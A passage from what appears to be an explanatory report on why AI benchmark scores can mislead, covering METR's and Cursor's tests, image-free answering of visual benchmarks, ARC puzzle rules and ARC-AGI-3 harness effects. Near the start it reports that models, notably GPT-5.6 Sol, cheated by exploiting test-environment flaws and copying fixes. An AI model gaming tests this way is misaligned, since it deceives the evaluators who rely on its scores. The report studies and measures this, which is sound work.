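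Cursor has a commercial interest here, since it sells a competing model and promotes its own benchmark. But its model, Composer 2.5, did worst, falling from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Pro. Jain writes that Cursor doesn't treat Composer's standard score as reliable, and that the score was "real in the narrow sense that the harness produced it". Jain would still allow web access in tests meant to measure how well an agent uses everything around it.

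### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cursor was able to rerun its test with the answers out of reach. Testers who can't do that have to decide how to score the attempts they already have, and that decision can affect the score more than anything the model did.

METR (2026) had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test included more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

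GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids to get a better score. The table shows how the estimate depends on what METR does with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon (95% confidence interval) |
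|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range its tasks can measure. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval around 71 hours. The exclusion may also bias the result, because if a model cheats mainly on tasks it finds difficult, the remaining attempts would be mostly on easier ones.

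The usual rule is the most cautious about giving credit, but it can underestimate a model that cheated on a task it could have done honestly. Cursor's results show how large the error could be. Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% on SWE-bench Pro if Cursor had counted every copied fix as a failure, but it scored 73% when it had to work without copied fixes.

METR instead based its overall judgment on benchmark results that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

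METR and Jain both point out that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. Cursor saw more attempts to cheat when it told models to keep working without stopping. A cheating rate from one test may therefore not apply to another, and a new model may need its own rerun with the loopholes closed before its score means much.

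## Right answers reached through a different ability

Blocking web access stops a model from copying the answer to a test question, but the model may still answer correctly without using the ability the question is supposed to measure. Suppose a tester shows it a photograph of an operation and asks what the scissors are doing. "Cutting" is a good guess even for someone who hasn't looked at the photograph. A model that gives this answer may be using general knowledge to make up for poor vision.

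Researchers can check whether a model needs the pictures by asking the same questions without them. *SurgCheck* (2026) reports this test on a model given extra training on questions about surgery. Without pictures, its score on questions about the action in the scene fell only from 79.4 to 72.6 out of 100. The model did need the pictures for questions about where things were.

### Visual questions without the pictures

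Models can also answer many questions on popular tests without seeing the images or video. According to *MMGist* (2026), models given only the text got 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers university subjects. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 58% and 63% on three video tests without any video. Language models that had never trained on images averaged about 39% to 45%.

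In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) first asked models 200 questions about images, such as what a licence plate says, without attaching any images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Asked about a tissue slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The researchers call these descriptions mirages.

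The researchers then gave four models six visual benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their scores without the images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the three models and three benchmarks with the most detailed results. MicroVQA is about microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM is a medical exam, and MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU. The last column covers only the questions left after the researchers cleaned each benchmark.

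| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, cleaned benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
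| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 72.8 |

The 70% to 80% figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would preserve at least half of any model's score. But on MicroVQA, which has five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without seeing any images, while random guessing would score about 20%.

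According to Asadi and colleagues' own counts, Gemini 3 Pro gained more from having images than it scored without them on the two medical benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, it got 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. This contradicts their claim that every model scored more without images than it gained from having them. On all three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro did worst of the three models without images and best with them, which suggests that it was actually using the images.

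To find out how much the wording of a test can give away, the researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model can therefore get a top score on this benchmark without being able to read an X-ray. The result doesn't show that the leading models use the same clues, because the small model had practised on that benchmark's questions.

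Testers often look for questions that a model can answer without the image by telling the model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse with this instruction than when the image was left out without comment. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model uses more of the hidden patterns in a test when it proceeds as if the image were there. The instruction may also have made the model more cautious. Either way, this method will probably miss some such questions.

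Mirages can also do harm outside tests, for instance when a patient's photo fails to upload. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. It named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, and melanoma was among its common answers. However, the prompt included a false statement that there was one attachment, which made mirages more likely.

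### Whether a model ignores the picture it has

A good score without the picture shows that the model didn't need it. The model may still use the picture when given one, just as a doctor who could guess a diagnosis from a patient's history may still look at the scan.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this inside two open models while the picture was present. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the picture, and trained simple classifiers to recognise these answers from the model's internal activity. In one set of tests, classifiers given one answer at a time were right 57% to 75% of the time, while those given two matched answers to compare, one mirage-like and one not, were right 71% to 97% of the time.

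Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms something like a false picture internally and answers from that, so removing clues from the question wouldn't help. Their label can't distinguish a model that ignored the picture from one that studied it and reached the same answer.

### Cleaning a benchmark

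Asadi and colleagues cleaned their benchmarks with a method they call B-Clean, which removes every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without the image. Only 23% to 26% of the questions were left. Most scores fell, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of the three benchmarks.

The method throws away many good questions. If three models guess at random among five options, the chance that at least one of them is right is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. B-Clean would therefore remove about half of a perfect benchmark. The questions that remain may also be unusually misleading, because every model guessed wrong on them from the text. That could explain why GPT-5.1 got only 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below what random guessing would score. The researchers warn readers not to treat the cleaned scores as absolute measures of ability.

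*DatBench* (2026) dealt with luck more carefully. It tested 27 models on the questions without the images and removed questions that the models could still answer, but it set a higher threshold for removing multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses are common. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends a more aggressive check, which is to train a model on the test itself to expose any shortcuts.

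Filtering out questions that models can answer without images may not keep working, because a public benchmark's questions can end up in the training data of later models. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could answer when it was built, yet the models in the table scored 45% to 50% on it without images.

### The right grid from an unintended rule

A model can also use a surface pattern instead of the idea a puzzle is about. Each ARC reasoning puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the solver has to work out that rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set of 480 such puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside".

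Most tests of this kind score only the final grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) also asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to state each puzzle's rule. The models received the puzzles as images or as text with a digit for each colour. The researchers judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, a different one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

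In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. The rule fitted all the examples, although the digits were arbitrary labels, but it gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

The table shows how often each model produced the correct grid and how often it stated the intended rule, with medium reasoning effort and Python available. The rule figures for text are derived from the percentages that Beger and colleagues published.

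| Model | Input | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 76% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55% | 57% |
| o3 | Images | 29% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 7% | 14% |

With text, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini had found the intended idea. About 27% of their correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. Claude is an exception. It stated the intended rule as often as o3 did, although o3 got far more grids right. About half of o3's lead came from grids with some other rule, and the rest came from applying the intended rule more reliably. (Claude also lost about four points for writing correct grids in the wrong format.)

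When the puzzles were presented as images, accuracy understated what the models had worked out. They often stated the intended rule but then got the size of the grid wrong or put an object slightly out of place. Gemini stated the right idea for about a quarter of the puzzles, but its accuracy was only 6%.

Without Python, more reasoning effort raised o3's accuracy on text from 68% to 77%, but the share of its rules that were the intended ones stayed at about 54%. With Python, more effort raised both by roughly nine points, so it isn't clear whether extra effort improves abstraction. Python itself made little difference to accuracy on text. On images at medium effort, it raised accuracy from 6% to 29%, but raised the share of intended rules only from about 30% to 40%. This suggests that Python, which gave o3 access to image-processing software, helped it more with reading and producing grids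 than with finding the rule.

A model's stated rule doesn't prove how it reached its answer. The rules matched the models' own grids in more than 90% of cases, whether or not the grids were correct. But when the researchers ran a sample of puzzles three times, a model's rule got the same label every time for only about 55% of the puzzles, although the overall percentages stayed stable.

The comparison with people is less certain. People saw the puzzles as images, and the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that went with people's correct grids. Estimates of people's accuracy also vary by study. Beger and colleagues count only first attempts and get 73%, slightly below o3's best score on text. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports 91% for people on the same benchmark.

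### Familiar puzzles in new symbols

If a model has learned patterns specific to the digits, changing the digits should lower its accuracy. Beger and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0, and changed nothing else. Averaged over two runs, accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

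The researchers take this as a sign that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the usual digits. But grids of punctuation might also be harder for a language model to read for unrelated reasons. Shuffling the digits, so that every 3 becomes a 7 and so on, would be a useful test because the grids would still be made of digits. The model also kept about four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so familiarity with the digits can't explain most of its success.

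Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who worked on the ConceptARC study, describes a similar experiment with school mathematics in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but subtracting the five smaller kiwis gives 185. All the models tested did substantially worse on the altered problems.

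Mitchell also describes a test in which GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, probably because it had seen the older problems. She points out that people who write exams for humans assume the test-taker hasn't memorised a large part of the Internet. When that assumption is wrong, a good mark on the bar exam may reflect memory more than legal reasoning.

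Mitchell argues more broadly that counting correct answers isn't enough, because a system can be right for the wrong reasons. Psychologists who study babies and animals face the same problem and spend years learning to design control experiments, but she says AI researchers generally haven't adopted such methods. Taking away the picture and changing the symbols are both controls of this kind, and both changed what a high score seemed to mean. She also claims that benchmark scores rarely predict what a system can do in the real world. These experiments don't establish that, because they show that a test measures the wrong thing but don't measure how well the system does a job.

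### A different route or a brittle one

People also solve test questions in different ways. A student who can rule out three of four answers without looking at the diagram is reasoning sensibly and would keep her marks. A model's method may likewise differ from a person's and be just as good. Beger and colleagues accept part of this. They don't call unintended rules incorrect, and they say that unhumanlike reasoning can be desirable, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences. They also concede that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits, though nobody has tested this.

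An unusual route isn't evidence of a weakness by itself, so a tester has to find a case where the intended route and the suspected shortcut give different answers. One ConceptARC puzzle is about the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude's rule picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This works when the shapes on top hide part of the bottom one, and it would have worked on all the puzzle's test grids. But if the top shape were a hollow frame, the rule could wrongly pick the frame, while someone looking for the overlap would still be right.

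Mitchell describes a neural network that learned to classify skin lesions but was more likely to call one malignant if there was a ruler in the photo, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions next to a ruler. Adding a ruler to a photo of a harmless mole would have exposed this, but more photos from the same source wouldn't have.

Changing the picture tests vision better than removing it. A tester can keep the question and change the picture so that the correct answer changes. A model that relies on the wording will tend to give the old answer. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes a benchmark that does the reverse, keeping each of its 540 images the same while wording the questions about it in several ways. Differences between the scores therefore reflect how much the wording helps.

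A rule that generalises should also work on many new cases. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of the usual three. The best model got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

If that model had always either found a general rule or failed completely, it would have solved all ten grids for about 63% of the puzzles. If its successes had been spread at random over all the grids, it would have done so for about 1% (0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). The real result is in between, so the model probably had a general rule for some puzzles and something less reliable for others. Careless mistakes also accumulate, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. A model that knows the rule but gets each grid right 90% of the time will complete all ten only 35% of the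 time. To tell a brittle rule from carelessness, a researcher would have to check whether the failed grids have something in common, such as two objects of the same size.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving, removing or recolouring an object, produced similar activity even when their rules were quite different. The activity corresponded much less to the designers' concepts, such as "inside and outside". This is some evidence that the models had formed general ideas of their own, though it doesn't show that they used those ideas to get the answers.

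How far a model's way of reaching answers has to generalise depends on what people will use the model for. A model that always says "cutting" will be right about most pictures of surgical scissors. But surgeons also use scissors to spread tissue apart, so a hospital would want to test the model on pictures of that use before relying on it.

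## How much of a score belongs to the software around the model

Changing the harness can change a model's score even when the model and the questions stay the same. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the foundation ARC Prize published two results for the model on the same set of games. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

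### A game without instructions

The games make up ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that ARC Prize released in March 2026. The earlier ARC puzzles show the solver a few worked examples, but ARC-AGI-3 puts the player into a small, unfamiliar video game without instructions. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to experiment to learn what the keys do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and nothing moves while the player thinks.

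The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, then

level score = (h / a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Using fewer actions than the person earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more than early ones, and an unfinished level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason or run tools between moves without lowering its score.

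The 62.7% is therefore not the share of games Astra won. A system that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline would score 63%, and one that matched the baseline but always failed the last of five levels would score 67%. ARC Prize observes that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Unfinished levels therefore probably lowered Astra's score more than wasted moves did.

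ARC Prize says people can solve all of the games, but this doesn't mean the average person would score 100%. The foundation tested each game on ten people and considered only games that at least two of them could finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. Another 110 games are private, and Astra's two scores come from 55 of these, the "semi-private" set.

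### What each harness keeps

ARC Prize calls its own software the Standard harness and the other one the Provider Adapter harness. They differ in what the model can still see when it chooses its next move.

Suppose the model presses a key and a red block slides to the left. In its hidden chain of thought, the model decides that the block probably pushes other objects and plans to test this against a wall. It then replies with its next move and a brief note. The Standard harness carries forward the note but not the hidden reasoning, so the model has to work out again anything it left out of the note. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning for the next request.

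The harnesses also handle long games differently. When OpenAI examined the official harness in July 2026, the harness discarded the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so only about 42 pictures would fit, even at one character per cell. A game can easily take more than 200 moves. By the middle of such a game, the model can no longer see most of what happened, unless it copied the important parts into later notes. The Provider Adapter instead condenses the earlier conversation, a method called compaction.

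The table shows how Astra did at each setting for reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two headline scores come from different rows because 62.7% was Astra's best result with the Standard harness and 99.9% was its best with the adapter. At any one setting, the choice of harness changed the score by 36 to 81 points. Reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $18,800 compared with about $26,100 for the 62.7% run.

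The first row is puzzling because the adapter added 61.5 points, even though a model that doesn't reason before it replies should have little hidden reasoning to preserve. Compaction, or some other difference in how the adapter handles the conversation, presumably accounts for much of that gain. Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little under the Standard harness, which is odd. With reasoning switched off, the model may have put more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. Runs with only one of the adapter's features switched on would help test both explanations.

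### Which scores to compare

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness for its "apples-to-apples" comparison because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The harness supplies everything a player needs to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions. The adapter is used to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for managing context. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores, each labeled.

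This is a change from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which said official scores would not involve any harness. (In this report, even a plain program that passes messages back and forth counts as a harness.) The change followed a dispute over an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored only 7.8%. ARC Prize had already searched the game logs of two older models for the causes of their failures, in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI writes that this analysis prompted it to look at Sol's attempts. Sol seemed slow and confused to OpenAI too, but the company traced much of the confusion to the harness.

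With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Because the scoring formula squares efficiency, a system could triple its score by finishing the same levels in about 40% fewer moves. But Sol also got further with the new settings, finishing all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

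François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks, largely accepted OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that comparing models with different settings might be unfair, but thought it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

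The comparison in The Decoder's headline, 38.3% for Sol against 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, has another problem. OpenAI's figure for Sol comes from the public games, which ARC Prize never uses for official scores because they are easier. Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% officially.

OpenAI made a similar comparison when it launched Astra. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, says the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 and lists its score of 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. Those older scores did not come from the adapter. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, which changes two settings to better match real-world use. Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI uses a generic harness "for a fair comparison" of how safely several models operate a computer.

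On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score for Opus 5 only at high effort, where Astra scored 54.8%. Astra is well ahead in both comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the site's launch coverage had repeated the comparison between 99.9% and 7.8% without mentioning the harness.

TNW also reports that OpenAI altered five figures in the announcement after publishing it, though the changes it describes are to other tests. A draft for journalists had given Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. That matches its adapter score at maximum effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the slightly better result at high effort. ARC Prize's two scores have held up so far, and the news site EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting them on 28 October.

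### Skill that the developers supplied

ARC Prize's suspicion of harnesses goes back to Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. A chess program may beat every human player without being able to learn another game. Chollet would measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, given the knowledge and experience it already has. This requires tasks that neither the system nor its developers have prepared for.

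Developers can also put their own skill into a harness. ARC Prize demonstrates this with a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people made. The program has no intelligence of its own, so its score is entirely due to the people who made the moves. Most harnesses are less blatant, but one that tells a model to map the level first and then try each key still contains a strategy that a person worked out.

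To see how far a harness helps beyond the games it was built for, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its public games, then tried them on all 25. With the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, where it had scored 0% alone. On the game BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. When ARC Prize (2026) announced the first prizes in its ARC-AGI-3 competition, it compared the Duke harness to the winning entry, in which a small open model writes and runs Python code as it plays.

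ARC Prize concludes that success with a harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. Its example doesn't quite show this, because the harness carried over very well to TR87 and not at all to BP35, and neither was among the three games the researchers had worked with. The success on TR87 does show that Opus 4.6 could read that game's grid and use its controls. The failure on BP35 is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked an ability the game requires, or the harness may have given it the wrong kind of help.

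In August 2026, the chip company NVIDIA reported that its agent system AVO, running Claude Opus 5, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The subtitle of NVIDIA's post says that AVO "elevates" the model from a 30% baseline. In the post, NVIDIA explains that this gap doesn't directly measure AVO's contribution, because the 100% covers only the public games, the 30% is an official ARC Prize score, and the two runs used different reasoning settings. A proper comparison would run Opus 5 on the same public games, at the same reasoning setting, with and without AVO.

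NVIDIA built AVO for programming jobs that go on for days, not as a set of answers to the games. In one job, it worked for a week on speeding up a piece of chip software. It keeps a memory of earlier attempts, and a supervising program steps in when the agent gets stuck. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA kept the agent but changed its tools and how it received feedback. NVIDIA did borrow ideas for the game interface from VISTA, a harness that other developers had already used on the benchmark.

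VISTA had finished all 183 public levels with Opus 5, using 7,542 moves to AVO's 6,624. The software maker Strands Agents claims 99.95% with the same model and a different harness. If several quite different harnesses do this well with Opus 5, the fine details of any one of them probably matter less than what they have in common, such as keeping a record of what the model has learned. But all three results come from developers who knew about the benchmark, and anyone can study the public games before designing a harness.

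### When the model makes its own aids

Chollet's argument is convincing against a harness that contains a strategy for the games, but much weaker against retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products, and neither contains anything about ARC-AGI-3. If Astra retains the fact that the red block pushes other objects, the model inferred that fact during the game, and the software only preserved it.

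The same reply applies to some tools. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around, then one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. It used a fourth to check its predictions against the screen. The developers supplied a place to run programs, and the model produced everything specific to the game. This looks a lot like the rapid learning that Chollet wants to measure.

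ARC Prize still treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratchpad. A model with an interpreter can try hundreds of moves in its own simulation of the game, while a person would have to do this in her head. The scoring makes this advantage larger because it doesn't count simulated moves as actions.

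Developers also build ideas from harnesses into models. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the example of chain of thought, which began as a harness that outside researchers put around GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's model o1. ARC Prize expects the best and most general harness ideas to be built into models too. If it is right, a rule against harnesses will repeatedly come to allow techniques it once forbade, even when the overall system works much as before.

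Even without a harness, a score can still reflect the developers' skill, because they can train the model for the test. They could train it on thousands of artificial games resembling those in ARC-AGI-3, and it would do well without a harness. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour numbers in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned them. The private games protect against this better than a ban on harnesses does, particularly because ARC Prize designed them to differ from the public ones.

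### Coding tests and Pokémon

Harnesses affect scores less on some ordinary coding tests, but they can still change which of two models looks better. The research organization Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

METR, however, found no clear advantage for commercial harnesses on its time-horizon tasks when it compared Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, with its own fairly simple harnesses. The choice of harness probably matters more on ARC-AGI-3 because the Standard harness removes most of the model's earlier thinking. Any reasonable coding harness lets a model run commands and look back at recent work, so replacing one with another may change little.

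Comparing what models achieve can be misleading if they had different aids. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue with a harness that read information from the game's memory and gave the model a text map of the areas it had explored. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing the nearly identical Pokémon Red at about the same time, had no such map and got much less far. Part of the difference came from the map, but a viewer who saw only each model's progress might have concluded that Gemini was far better at navigating.

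According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, by July 2026 with a harness that supplied only the screen image. That is better evidence that a model can see where it is and plan a route, since the software no longer did part of that work. It is weaker evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because Pokémon guides are all over the Internet. Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games it could not have read about, but the harness in that test discarded its reasoning. The two results differ in too many ways for either to explain the other.

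### A missing ability or an obstacle

Whether a harness hides a weakness depends on what the test is meant to measure. In a test of vision or navigation, the text map in Pokémon Blue does some of the work being tested, so a lower score without it would reveal a missing ability. In a test of how well a model chooses its team and attacks, the same map removes an unrelated obstacle, as large print does in a mathematics exam.

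ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can explore an unfamiliar game, work out its rules and goal, and plan a way to win. Astra's 99.9% shows that it can do this in these games when its earlier thoughts stay available. People also remember their earlier thoughts as they play, so in this respect the adapter is closer to the conditions of ARC Prize's human testers. Playing under the Standard harness is more like a chess game in which a new player takes over after every move, with only a record of recent moves and a few notes. We wouldn't conclude from a loss in that game that the players couldn't play chess.

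The Standard score is still evidence about Astra itself, because it depends on how well the model decides what to write down. A model that does this badly will have trouble whenever a long job outgrows its context window or passes to another copy of the model. Astra's 62.7% suggests that it has a real weakness in this skill but doesn't lack it completely.

Some of that weakness may just be habit. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so Astra probably had little practice at games where its reasoning is lost after every move. The standard prompt printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper includes the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," but no warning that everything else will be lost. Testers could add that warning and run the games again. If Astra then took fuller notes and scored much higher, much of the gap would have come from misunderstanding the conditions.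 If its score stayed near 62.7%, the case for a real weakness in note-taking would be stronger.

Neither harness tests long-term memory storage. The adapter preserves Astra's reasoning within a game, but it does so in a long context, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as working memory. To test storage, a researcher could let Astra finish a game, then start a new session with nothing carried over and give it another game with the same hidden rules. A person who had played the first game would probably need fewer moves in the second. A model with fixed weights and no notes would have to start exploring again, even if it had scored 99.9% on the first game.
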